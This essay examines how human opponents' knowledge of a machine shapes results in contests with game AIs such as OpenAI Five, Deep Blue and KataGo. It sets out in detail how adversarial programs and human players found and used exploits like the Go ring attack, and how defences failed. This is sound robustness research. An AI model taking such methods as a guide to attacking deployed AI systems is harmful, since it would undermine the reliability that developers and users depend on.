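# How knowing the opponent is an AI changes contests between people and machines

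## What a contest between a person and a machine measures

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against teams from the public over four days in April 2019. But one team beat it ten times in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the streak to a single strategy, split-pushing, in which players attack several parts of the map at once and avoid one big fight.

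People have used contests between humans and machines as public tests of artificial intelligence for more than thirty years. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, IBM's backgammon program, finished one point behind a former world champion over forty games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½ in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces this history and notes that commentators readily treated each score as a judgment of machine intelligence in general.

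The scores depend on how people behave as well as on the machine. People who know they are facing a program may hunt for its weak points, try harder, or give up sooner, and people who mark its work may be kinder or harsher than they would be to a person. As a result, the same system can look much stronger or much weaker, and whoever organises the comparison makes most of the choices that decide which.

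### A result belongs to a pair

The 99.4% is OpenAI Five's win rate against the 3,193 teams that played it under OpenAI's conditions, which included a pool of 17 heroes (playable characters) instead of the full game's 117. It is useless for predicting how the team with ten wins would do. OpenAI Five had beaten OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 the week before, but nobody would conclude from this that the ten-win team was better at Dota than OG. The team had a method for beating this particular opponent. Results like these apply to a particular machine playing particular people under particular conditions, so a claim that leaves out the people is incomplete.

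Human opponents differ above all in what they know about the machine. A naive opponent does not know that the other side is a machine, or knows nothing about how it plays, like a club player who meets a disguised program on an internet chess server. An informed opponent knows that the other side is a machine and may have studied its games, like a professional who receives its game records a month before the match. A practised opponent has played the machine many times while looking for its weaknesses, as the Dota team had by the end of its streak. Everyone in the Dota event knew that the opponent was a program, but the average team played it little more than twice. The program's 99.4% win rate therefore comes mostly from games against people who had hardly any time to learn its habits.

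To turn a win rate into a statement about strength, chess players use the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the difference between two players predicts their expected score. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and, solved for the difference,

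d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

A machine that scores 80% against naive opponents has odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, which gives the machine a lead of about 241 points. If the same machine, unchanged, scores 50% against practised opponents, the odds are even and both the logarithm and the lead are zero. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect the machine to win four games in five against the practised opponents, who would actually split the games with it.

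Elo ratings also assume that leads add up. If A leads B by 241 points and B leads C by 241, then A leads C by 482 and should score about 94% against C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this fails. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of more than 600 points over a superhuman player. Yet human amateurs beat the new program, and KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. Since each of the three beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of three ratings can describe their results.

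The result of a contest depends on its conditions as well as its players. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest can favour one side: what each side perceives, how it can act, how much it has played, what recorded knowledge it can draw on, how much computation it has, whether emotion and fatigue affect it, and how much common sense it brings from outside the game. They conclude that complete fairness would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Since some advantage will always remain, designers must report the conditions of a match and limit their claims to those conditions.

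The same dependence appears when people and machines take the same test without meeting. "Human-level" claims vary with the benchmark and with the people who supply the reference score, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving the human group the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine, and proposes that the group be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Even then, the way a tester sets the task can hold one side's score below its ability, so *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up Firestone's distinction between performance (what someone scores) and competence (what someone can do). In a contest, unlike a shared test, the human's moves are replies to the machine's, and they change with what the human knows about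 the machine.

### What knowledge of the machine changes

Knowing that the opponent is an AI can affect the result by changing the person's strategy, effort, nerve and expectations, and, if there is a judge, the scoring. Each of these changes can favour either side.

Knowing that the opponent is a machine affects strategy most directly. Anti-computer play means choosing moves because they trouble a machine, including moves that would be poor against a person. Chess programs of the 1990s and early 2000s looked ahead a limited number of moves and then estimated who stood better, so a grandmaster could aim for a small advantage that would matter only beyond the point where the search stopped. Vladimir Kramnik won two games of his 2002 match against the program Deep Fritz with this kind of patient play. But this knowledge can also lead a person to lose games. In 1997 Kasparov chose unusual openings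 to take Deep Blue out of its stored library of opening moves, but the plan failed because the resulting positions did not suit his style.

Some anti-computer play is an exploit, a way of playing that repeatedly beats one particular system without being strong play in general. OpenAI used its Dota event to look for exploits. Its announcement said that its earlier one-against-one bot had been vulnerable to clever strategies and that it did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. Wang and colleagues' Go program plays an exploit that a person can learn. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the program's games. The human builds a small group of stones, lures the machine into surrounding it with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it before the machine reacts. The expert won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot then on the Go server KGS,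 equivalent to a lead of about 458 Elo points, and won even after giving the bot extra stones at the start.

Effort is harder to measure. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) pooled experiments that compared how people felt when they competed against a human and against a computer. Across eight studies, motivation was 0.44 standard deviations higher against humans (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.65). The individual results vary widely. One study offered people another game against the same opponent after a contest in logical thinking, and its three comparisons were near zero (−0.05, 0.05 and 0.19); a second study with the same kind of measure found 0.59. The two largest gaps, 0.97 and 0.72, come from studies in which participants actually played a person in one condition and a program in the other, so part of each gap may reflect how the two opponents played. Ito's figures also measure enjoyment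 and drive rather than performance. Less motivated players plausibly lose more games, but that would need separate evidence.

Some people try harder against a machine. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls a game against a chess computer sold under his name. He was getting into trouble and knew that people would see a draw or a loss as a publicity stunt, so he tried harder and found a sacrifice that the machine should have refused.

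Twelve years later Kasparov's nerve seems to have worked against him. In the second game of the 1997 match he resigned because he believed that Deep Blue had a clear path to victory, but spectators following on the internet found a move that would have forced a draw. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that the news shook his confidence and may have affected his later games. A grandmaster, in recollections on the Chess Tigers site, argues that Kasparov was still much the stronger player and lost because his nerves failed. That is one expert's opinion about a six-game match, and it can't be tested.

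Expectations also affected the Dota figures. Of OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games that the human team abandoned, some right after choosing heroes and before play began. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often quit games they are losing, though they acknowledge that a few players left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five has 4,075 wins and 42 losses, which lowers its win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. The Elo lead implied by that rate drops from about 894 points to about 795, because near 100% a tiny change in win rate means a large change in rating. It is also unknown how many of the teams that quit would have kept playing against humans. An organiser who expects people to give up early should set the rule for unfinished games before the first game starts.

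The rules of a board game settle who has won, but essays, translations and pictures need a judge, who may know, or think they know, which work came from the machine. A judge who expects machine prose to be hollow may mark it down, while one who is impressed that a machine can write at all may mark it up. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) review earlier research on advice and note that people sometimes discount and sometimes favour an algorithm's judgement, depending on the task and on how much control they keep. Marking an essay differs from taking advice, so these findings give reason to expect bias among judges in either direction but don't show how large it is.

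### Hiding the machine, and telling two effects apart

Organisers can prevent much of this by blinding, which means keeping players or judges from knowing which side is the machine. An organiser might blind the players by entering the program under an ordinary user name in an online ladder, where strangers play ranked games. An editor might blind the judges by removing the names from essays and setting them all in the same typeface. Either method can fail through a leak, a clue that lets people recognise the machine, such as a chess account spending exactly four seconds on every move.

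Organisers sometimes overlook a drawback of blinding. People who do not know they face a machine cannot prepare for it, so a blind match measures how the machine performs against opponents who have not prepared for it, not how it would fare against someone who had spent a month looking for an exploit.

In an open match, two effects change the human's behaviour at once. The label effect is the change caused by what people are told about the opponent, when the opponent itself stays the same. If two groups play the same program, and the group told it is a computer resigns earlier than the group told it is a person, the difference is a label effect. The opponent effect is the change caused by how the opponent actually plays. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025), people did better against bots with a fixed strategy than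 against other people, and predicted the bots' moves more accurately, which suggests that they had picked up the pattern.

A match in which everyone knows which side is the machine cannot separate the effect of how the machine plays (the opponent effect) from the effect of being told it is a machine (the label effect). Designers need to know which effect they are seeing, because an opponent effect is specific to one system and may vanish when its developers retrain it, while a label effect depends on the organiser's announcement. The wording of that announcement also matters. Ferraz and Houf varied label and opponent separately in an auction and found that different descriptions pushed people's bidding in opposite directions.

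A match designer should first decide which human opponents the claim will cover, because the later choices depend on it. The next step is to decide what those people may study beforehand and whether the developers may alter the machine once the match is agreed. The designer then sets the number of games, how fast the machine may act and how much of the game it may see. After that, the designer decides whether to hide that the opponent is a machine, what to tell the players and how to find out what they believed. If people will mark the work, the designer finally decides how to keep them from knowing who or what produced it.

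## Say which human opponents the claim covers

A claim that a machine beats people may be about typical opponents, people who have practised against that machine, or the most damaging opponent possible. The same system can score very differently against each, so the designer has to choose between them before planning the match.

Some notation keeps them apart. Let V(M, h) be the expected score per game of machine M against opponent h, counted as in the Elo formula, with the handicap, the time limits and the computing power held fixed. The average over a named population is

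A = Σ p(h) × V(M, h)

where p(h) is the chance that an opponent drawn from the population is h. Now let everyone play k games of practice against M first, and write h_k for the person who comes out of that practice. The average becomes

P(k) = Σ p(h) × V(M, h_k).

The worst case is

W = min V(M, h)

where h ranges over every possible way of playing, including ways that no human has thought of.

Exploitability measures how far W falls below what a perfect player could guarantee. Wang and colleagues define it as the amount by which the best possible opponent's result exceeds the game's minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. If the players take turns moving first, that value is ½ by symmetry, so exploitability is ½ − W. It is 0 for a perfect player and ½ for a machine that some opponent can always beat.

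In an invented example, a Go program scores 0.99 against ordinary club players and 0.03 against anyone who knows a certain trick. If one player in a thousand knows the trick, the average score A is 0.989, an Elo lead of about 780 points. That is almost the same as the 0.990 it would score if nobody knew the trick. If, after more practice, one player in ten knows it, A falls to 0.894 and the lead to about 370 points. In both cases W is at most 0.03, which would put the program at least 600 points or so behind.

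Most public events estimate A. The Dota win rate and the online ladder rating of AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II program, were both averages of this kind. To estimate P(k), an organiser has to let people play the k games. Nobody can calculate W for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but W can be no higher than the machine's win rate against any one opponent. Wang and colleagues' program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so W for that version and setting of KataGo was at most 0.027, and exploitability was at least 0.473.

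### Handicap stones and the programs of the 1990s

Go players have a scale for such comparisons because they can even out a mismatch with handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and puts an agreed number of stones on the board before White's first move. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. By convention, each grade of difference is worth one stone, so a 3 kyu gets three stones against a 1 dan.

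computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses this convention to turn games between people and programs into ranks. It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ grades. Black would have the first move in an even game too, and would pay White some points for it. Number the ranks so that 6 dan is 6, 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 6 kyu is −5. A program that holds its own against a person of rank r who gives it n stones then has a rank of about

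r − (n − ½).

In 1997 HandTalk, then the leading program, won two of three games against trainee professionals of about 6 dan who gave it an 11-stone handicap. The formula gives 6 − 10½ = −4½, which the site rounds to 6 kyu.

The warning about practised opponents comes from computer-go.info's main list of games, which Nick Wedd maintains. In 1995 two of three trainees, who had each played HandTalk only once before, gave it 13 stones and lost, which implies that it was about 8 kyu. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, gave it 20 stones and won, which implies about 25 kyu. At 8 kyu, it would have needed only three stones for a fair game against him.

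Wedd's list is inconsistent about Gailly's game. The introduction gives the handicap as 20 stones, but the table lists 17 against HandTalk and records the 20-stone win against another program, Go++. With 17 stones, the estimate is 22 kyu. The table also describes the 1995 opponents as youth champions aged nine and ten, so 6 dan may overstate their strength. The 1997 match is a better comparison. It puts HandTalk at 6 kyu eight months before the date the table gives for Gailly's win, and the gap is still 16 grades.

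Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for prizes. Wedd thinks it matters more that Gailly had spent many games looking for the program's weaknesses. That seems right, because the commercial version would have to be 16 grades weaker to explain the whole gap. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* also lists Gailly beating HandTalk at 12, 13 and 14 stones. He won by 6 points at 13 stones and by 117 at 14, which would fit a player who was still learning the program, although the list doesn't date the games. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because nobody knows whether a stone is worth the same at every level, and Wedd leaves games with 18 stones or more off his graph.

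Martin Müller, a 6 dan amateur who studied Go programs, gave the largest handicap in the records. At the US Go Congress in August 1998, he gave 29 stones to The Many Faces of Go, then one of the strongest programs in the world, and won by six points (Müller 2001, *Two Representative Computer Go Games*).

Müller began by scattering stones around the board to look for weak spots, and the program defended well. Then he used a messy fight in the bottom left corner to make one of his groups safe, and kept creating complications from there. In Go a group can't be captured if it surrounds two separate empty areas, called eyes, but by move 85 the program's group in that corner had only one. The program used too many moves trying to rescue it and attacking Müller's loose stones in the centre. From move 207 he cut off a second group, in the lower right, whose two eye areas looked safe but depended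 on each other in a way that the program missed. Capturing it made the score close, and he overtook the program in the final stage, when the players settle the last boundaries.

Müller judged most of the program's moves quite reasonable. Its conceptual error was to fight a stronger player on even terms when slow, very safe moves would have kept part of its enormous lead. Another strong amateur playing it an ordinary game would have had no reason to notice this error, because fighting hard is sensible when the score is level. Müller doubted that caution alone would have prevented its loss. Janice Kim, a professional, had already beaten HandTalk at a similar handicap. According to the game lists, she gave it 25 stones and won by a few points.

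Müller's win puts Many Faces at about 24 kyu on Wedd's scale. A few months later, Many Faces won the 1998 Ing Cup, the main tournament for Go programs. In 2001 a later version beat a Korean trainee who gave it 15 stones, which implies a rank near 10 kyu.

Wedd thought the problem became smaller from 2008, when all the leading programs adopted Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to help choose moves. Gailly could learn that a program would blunder in a particular position and then steer towards that position, but a program with a random element may not repeat the blunder.

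### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo combines Monte Carlo search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any program of 2008. A person could not beat it by memorising its mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead used a second program to find a general method for beating it.

That program started from random play and trained only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it would. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against KataGo searching more deeply. Search is measured in visits, the number of times per move that a program examines a position, and a few thousand visits are enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

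The first weakness it found was close to a technicality. KataGo would pass in a position that any person would regard as won, the attacker would pass too, and the game would end. The attacker then won because computer scoring rules count dead stones that human players would agree to remove. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

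A new attacker, trained the same way against the patched program, learned to capture rings of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. KataGo did better with far more search, but still lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where one move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

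A person can use the attack because it does not depend on a fixed sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who won on KGS, also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. He gave the KGS bot nine extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win practically every game against anyone. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs with the same attack.

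People applied the method to new opponents more successfully than the attacking program did. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Designers therefore can't learn how a machine would do against practised humans just by testing it against an automated attacker trained against a different machine.

### What happened when developers tried to close the gap

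In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair it by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

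Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against attackers that could adapt. The first was the one KataGo's developers were already using, with more than twice as much of the special training. The second had nine rounds, in each of which a copy of KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved copy. For the third, they trained a program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. This program reached the level of top human players and won two of its three games against professionals.

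All three lost to newly trained attackers. The table gives the attackers' win rates with ring attacks.

| Defended system | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 visits |
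| Vision transformer program | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and each one worked against the attackers it had trained on. The copy of KataGo in the nine-round contest learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker found a ring with a slightly different group of stones inside. Human players hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

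The December 2023 network also had a new weakness that did not involve a ring. It gave away two stones for no reason, and then a rule against repeating positions stopped it from taking a stone back. The attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. Its advantage shrank when KataGo searched more.

A failed attack is weak evidence about W. One new attacker won only 4% of its games against the nine-round copy at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. A different attacker won 42% against the same copy at sixteen times as many visits. An evaluator who had trained only the first would have thought the copy nearly safe. Anyone who reports that nobody could beat a system should therefore say who tried, with what access and with how much computing power.

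Most of this evidence is from before 2025, and nothing published since shows a strong Go program that resists new attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, describes MADRID, a method that uses fewer resources to look for weaknesses. It searches for varied situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. This could make it practical to list more weak spots, but an opponent would still have to steer the game into them.

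### The same program in 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, taking two stones in each. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts that head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

Shin is as well informed an opponent as the ordinary game can offer. He studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He still lost the first game, after KataGo's second move surprised him and upset his whole preparation. In the second, he chose an opening that filled a large part of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4½ points. He won the third by 11½ points, and with it the match, as 강성전 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서,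 카타고에 역전승*.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that under these terms KataGo was a grade or two stronger than the best human. A month later Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the top Go programs, even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that the method is to play like a fool, making chaotic moves that the program follows until its position collapses. He credited people who had first used weak programs to beat strong ones. Ke presented no games as evidence, but the method matches what Pelrine had done against an earlier version of KataGo.

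The world's best player needed a two-stone head start, while someone with the right trick could apparently give KataGo nine stones. On Wedd's scale the difference is ten grades, although the versions, computers and time limits were not the same. PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) that Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years before. Shin's achievement was to win a match with two stones and a large time advantage without using the trick.

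### Does an exploit count against a machine's strength?

Some players and researchers think the ring attack proves that KataGo lacks a basic skill. Others see it as a curiosity that is irrelevant to how well the program plays Go.

One argument for ignoring it is that ranks are meant to predict the results of ordinary games, where large rings almost never form unless somebody sets out to build one. David Wu, KataGo's creator, made a related point in reply to *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post arguing that strong humans can beat the strongest Go programs. He thinks the network learned a simple method for judging how close a group is to capture, by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. He estimates that this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training did little to push the network toward a more complicated method that also handles rings. He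 was over 70% confident in this explanation.

Winning with the trick doesn't make a person a better Go player. The attacking program loses to amateurs, and Ke said that the method wins by finding a bug, not by real strength. A low W doesn't prove much on its own either. The human champion also has a low W, because KataGo beats him without any trick.

Wang and colleagues answer this last point by requiring the results to form the rock-paper-scissors pattern, not just show a defeat. A merely stronger player could not produce that pattern, so it points to a specific weakness, but it doesn't show whether the weakness matters. The passing trick met the same test, yet it worked mainly because people and computers count the score differently, and a simple patch fixed that.

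The ring attack is harder to dismiss. KataGo misjudged, with great confidence, whether a large group would live or die, which is among the first things a Go student learns to judge. Tseng and colleagues propose a useful standard called human robustness, under which a machine should not make game-losing blunders that a human would not make. Players can quickly explain the ring attack to a novice and show how to defend against it. KataGo met thousands of such positions in training and still lost to variants that look almost the same to a person, which suggests that it learned many particular rings but not the general rule.

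Wu's explanation fits both readings, since a shortcut that works 99.9% of the time is still a shortcut. He put part of the blame on convolutional networks, but Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had the same weakness, which makes that less likely. They suspect the training method instead. When a program trains only against itself, its opponent has the same blind spot and so seldom exploits it.

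The evidence supports both sides, since KataGo has a gap in its understanding of Go and is also stronger than any professional in an ordinary game. They disagree about what "strength" means, and an organiser can avoid that dispute by stating which number the match estimates. The claim that KataGo beats professionals who play it normally is well supported, but the claim that no human can beat it has been false since at least 2023.

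Which number people need usually depends on how they will use the machine. Someone buying a practice partner for a Go club can rely on the average over club players. If a server offers prize money for beating its bot, the organiser should expect people to practise, and needs P(k) for a large k. If opponents can run copies of the machine and train against them, as Wang and colleagues did, even P(k) for humans is too optimistic, and the organiser needs the machine's lowest score against a serious attacker.

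An average over human players should also come with a date, because it can change as players learn new attacks. KataGo appeared in 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it for three years without anyone publishing the ring attack. W was low throughout that time, but the average barely reflected it. Once the games were public, people learned the attack from them, and the average over players willing to use it fell even for unaltered versions of KataGo.

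## Set what the human may study and whether the machine may change

Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, which is how the ring attack spread among human players. In an arranged match, the human usually sees only what the contract allows. The contract's two most important terms cover what the human may see of the machine before play (access) and whether the developers may change it after an agreed date (freezing). Chess players and programmers argued over both for about fifteen years, while the best programs could beat grandmasters but still had weaknesses that a grandmaster could target.

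### Why chess programs had weaknesses to aim for

A chess program of that period chose its moves by searching a tree. It listed its own legal moves, then every reply to each, then every answer to those replies. Programmers call one move by one side a ply. At a set depth the program stopped and applied an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number by counting pieces and judging such things as pawn structure and the safety of the king. It then worked back to the present position, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself:

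v(s, 0) = e(s)

v(s, d) = max v(s′, d − 1) if the program is to move, and min v(s′, d − 1) if the opponent is

Here e is the evaluation function, d is the number of plies left to search, and s′ runs over the positions one move away from s.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so an eight-ply search has about 2.3 trillion end positions. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice, reduces that to about three million at best, but each extra ply still multiplies the work by about six. In 1997 Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second and normally spent three minutes on a move. By this arithmetic it could search about 13 plies ahead, or six or seven moves by each side, though programs also followed some forcing lines further.

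Events after the last ply searched can affect a program's choice of move only if its evaluation function anticipates them. Programmers call the errors caused by missing such events the horizon effect. Suppose a program's bishop has no escape and will be captured in four moves. If the program gives up a pawn that its opponent must stop to capture, it delays the loss of the bishop until just after the search ends. The search therefore treats the move as losing a pawn to save the bishop, when the program will actually lose both.

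*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that players found in the chess programs of the 1990s. Karsten Müller is a chess grandmaster, and Jonathan Schaeffer led the team behind the draughts program Chinook. The first weakness is closed positions, in which locked pawns block the middle of the board. Pieces have to manoeuvre behind the pawns for many moves before anyone can break through, so the benefit of a good plan came too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. Programs also overvalued material, misjudged many endgames, and counted a permanently trapped piece at full value.

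Darryl Johansen, an Australian master, used the first of these weaknesses in 1991 against Deep Thought, the machine that became Deep Blue. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn past its neighbours to lock the centre. The only active plan available to Deep Thought was to advance a pawn on the other side of its king, but its search did not lead it to that plan. It made waiting moves for much of the next fifteen turns while Johansen built an attack on the opposite wing. He won in 37 moves.

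A fortress, an arrangement of pieces and pawns that the opponent can't break into however much extra material they have, takes the same idea further. Because the extra material stays on the board, every position in the tree gets a score that favours the attacker, and the scores don't show the program that it is making no progress. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, used a fortress in a three-minute online game against Rybka, then the strongest chess program. He locked the board with pawns and gave up some material, which put Rybka ahead by its own count. Then he moved his pieces back and forth. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a program that scores itself as winning will avoid a draw. Rybka eventually pushed a pawn to avoid one, opened its own position, and lost.

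### What practice was worth

Two annual events show what people gained by playing programs repeatedly. At the Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, a human played a computer in every game. At the Harvard Cup in the United States, the humans were all grandmasters and each side had 25 minutes per game.

David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, entered Aegon in 1990 at the age of 67. He lost to the program Hitech in 24 moves after apparently trying early on to take it out of its opening book (its stored library of opening moves), and finished with four points out of six. In 1992 and 1993, having learned what worked, he scored 11½ out of 12 across the two events. Against the usual advice to keep the position dull and closed, he gave up a pawn, which raised the program's estimate of its own position and led it to play too ambitiously, and then he attacked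 its king. When he beat Hitech in 1993, material was equal, but the program had a permanently trapped rook.

Other players found that common strategies against computers could fail against a particular program. In 1995 Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, followed the common plan of simplifying to an endgame against MChess Pro, and lost. In a 1994 game, Alexander Shabalov played an unusual second move to take the program WChess out of its stored openings. WChess gave up a pawn for a better position, as a human might, and won.

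The programs gained more than the humans. The human share of the points at the Harvard Cup fell from 84% in 1989 to 65% in 1995, although the line-ups changed and mostly commercial programs played after the first year. At Aegon the computers finished ahead for the first time in 1993, by 98½ to 93½. Müller and Schaeffer warn against treating the Aegon scores as the results of an experiment, because both sides changed too much from year to year. Bronstein's improvement is still good evidence that practice helped him, since he improved even though he was aging and the programs were getting stronger.

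Joel Benjamin learned faster than almost anyone. He had 14 wins, five draws and no losses against computers at the Harvard Cup before 1995. In August 1996 IBM hired him to work full time on Deep Blue.

### Deep Blue and the moving target

IBM's team had already fixed a machine during a match. In Copenhagen in 1993, a prototype of Deep Blue played four games against Bent Larsen, Denmark's strongest grandmaster. Larsen won the first by exchanging all the machine's knights, leaving it with two bishops and no open lines for them to use. The developers found that they had limited the search too tightly in complex positions and that the program was failing to open diagonals for its bishops. They made adjustments that at least partly removed the weakness before game two, and the remaining three games were draws.

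Kasparov had the advantage of learning in the 1996 match. He lost the first game, then took four points from the next five. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) says that he studied the program's play during the match and found weaknesses to exploit. The developers had been reluctant to alter the program between games because they had no time to test changes. C. J. Tan, who managed the project, agreed in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that Kasparov had learned how strong the machine was and adjusted his strategy.

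The terms for 1997 made it harder for Kasparov to do that again. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the rules let the developers modify the program between games. IBM also refused Kasparov's request to study other games that Deep Blue had played, so he practised against commercial programs. IBM's team could look up the games of his whole career, and it had its own grandmasters. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who designed the chess chips, says that one of them, Benjamin, played the machine daily and was allowed to take moves back. He could try one idea after another until he found a position that it handled badly, and the team then fixed the weakness.

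One of those sessions shaped the second game. Textbooks advise players to put their rooks on an open file, a column without pawns. Benjamin showed the team that it is often better to line up the heavy pieces on a closed file and keep the option of opening it. The team gave this option a bonus in the evaluation function. In game two, Deep Blue massed its pieces behind a closed file, and Kasparov had to spend the game defending against a breakthrough that could come at any time.

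Kasparov's Time article *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* set out the standard anti-computer plan of the day, which was to avoid early fights, play slowly, wait for positional mistakes and then make no tactical errors. It worked against Deep Blue only in game one. Schaeffer and Plaat think he prepared poorly because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than the programs people could buy. But the contract left him only those programs to practise against, which explains some of what they call disbelief.

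His openings followed from the same plan. He began the third game with a one-square pawn move that grandmasters almost never play, and in the fourth he used an opening he had never tried in a tournament. Both of his losses came in defences that his rival Anatoly Karpov liked to play, and that Kasparov knew mainly from playing against them.

### The resignation and the suspicion

The horizon effect also played a part in how game two ended. Kasparov resigned when he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other king can't escape. Schaeffer and Plaat say the line was too long for Deep Blue's search. Kasparov had based his preparation on the limits of that search, but he wrote that he had trusted the machine not to overlook such a chance, and he resigned on that assumption. With a draw there and the same results elsewhere, the match would have ended 3–3.

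Kasparov was more troubled by how much the machine seemed to change overnight. Michael Khodarkovsky, who worked with him during the match, gives the camp's view in *A new era*, written with Leonid Shamkovich. In game one, they write, Deep Blue chased material like any other computer. In game two it passed up extra pawns to keep Kasparov from getting any counterplay, and it spent fifteen minutes on one move after taking three or four on most others. They guessed that IBM had altered the scoring between the games, or had hidden the machine's real style in the first. From then on, they say, they could never be sure which Deep Blue they would face. Kasparov went further and suggested that a person had chosen some of the moves. IBM denied it and said people had intervened only between games.

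Most of the contrast has an ordinary explanation. Schaeffer and Plaat say that Deep Blue took about fifteen minutes over the move that most amazed Kasparov because the search kept changing its first choice. The program had been about to take material when a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it searched for a better move. Kasparov's helpers put the long think a few moves earlier. Game one was also a poor sample of the machine's play because its king-safety scoring was badly set. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that just before the match the team had raised the weights for king safety so far that the score reached its ceiling, and the program could no longer distinguish a bad king position from a disastrous one.

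So the evidence for a large secret repair between games one and two is weak, although nothing in the rules forbade one. In Hsu's account, a late change by the team had damaged the program, which shows why developers hesitate to make repairs. The permission to make changes still hurt Kasparov, because he couldn't tell a repair from normal variation in play, and a player who expects his opponent to change has less reason to trust what he learned the day before.

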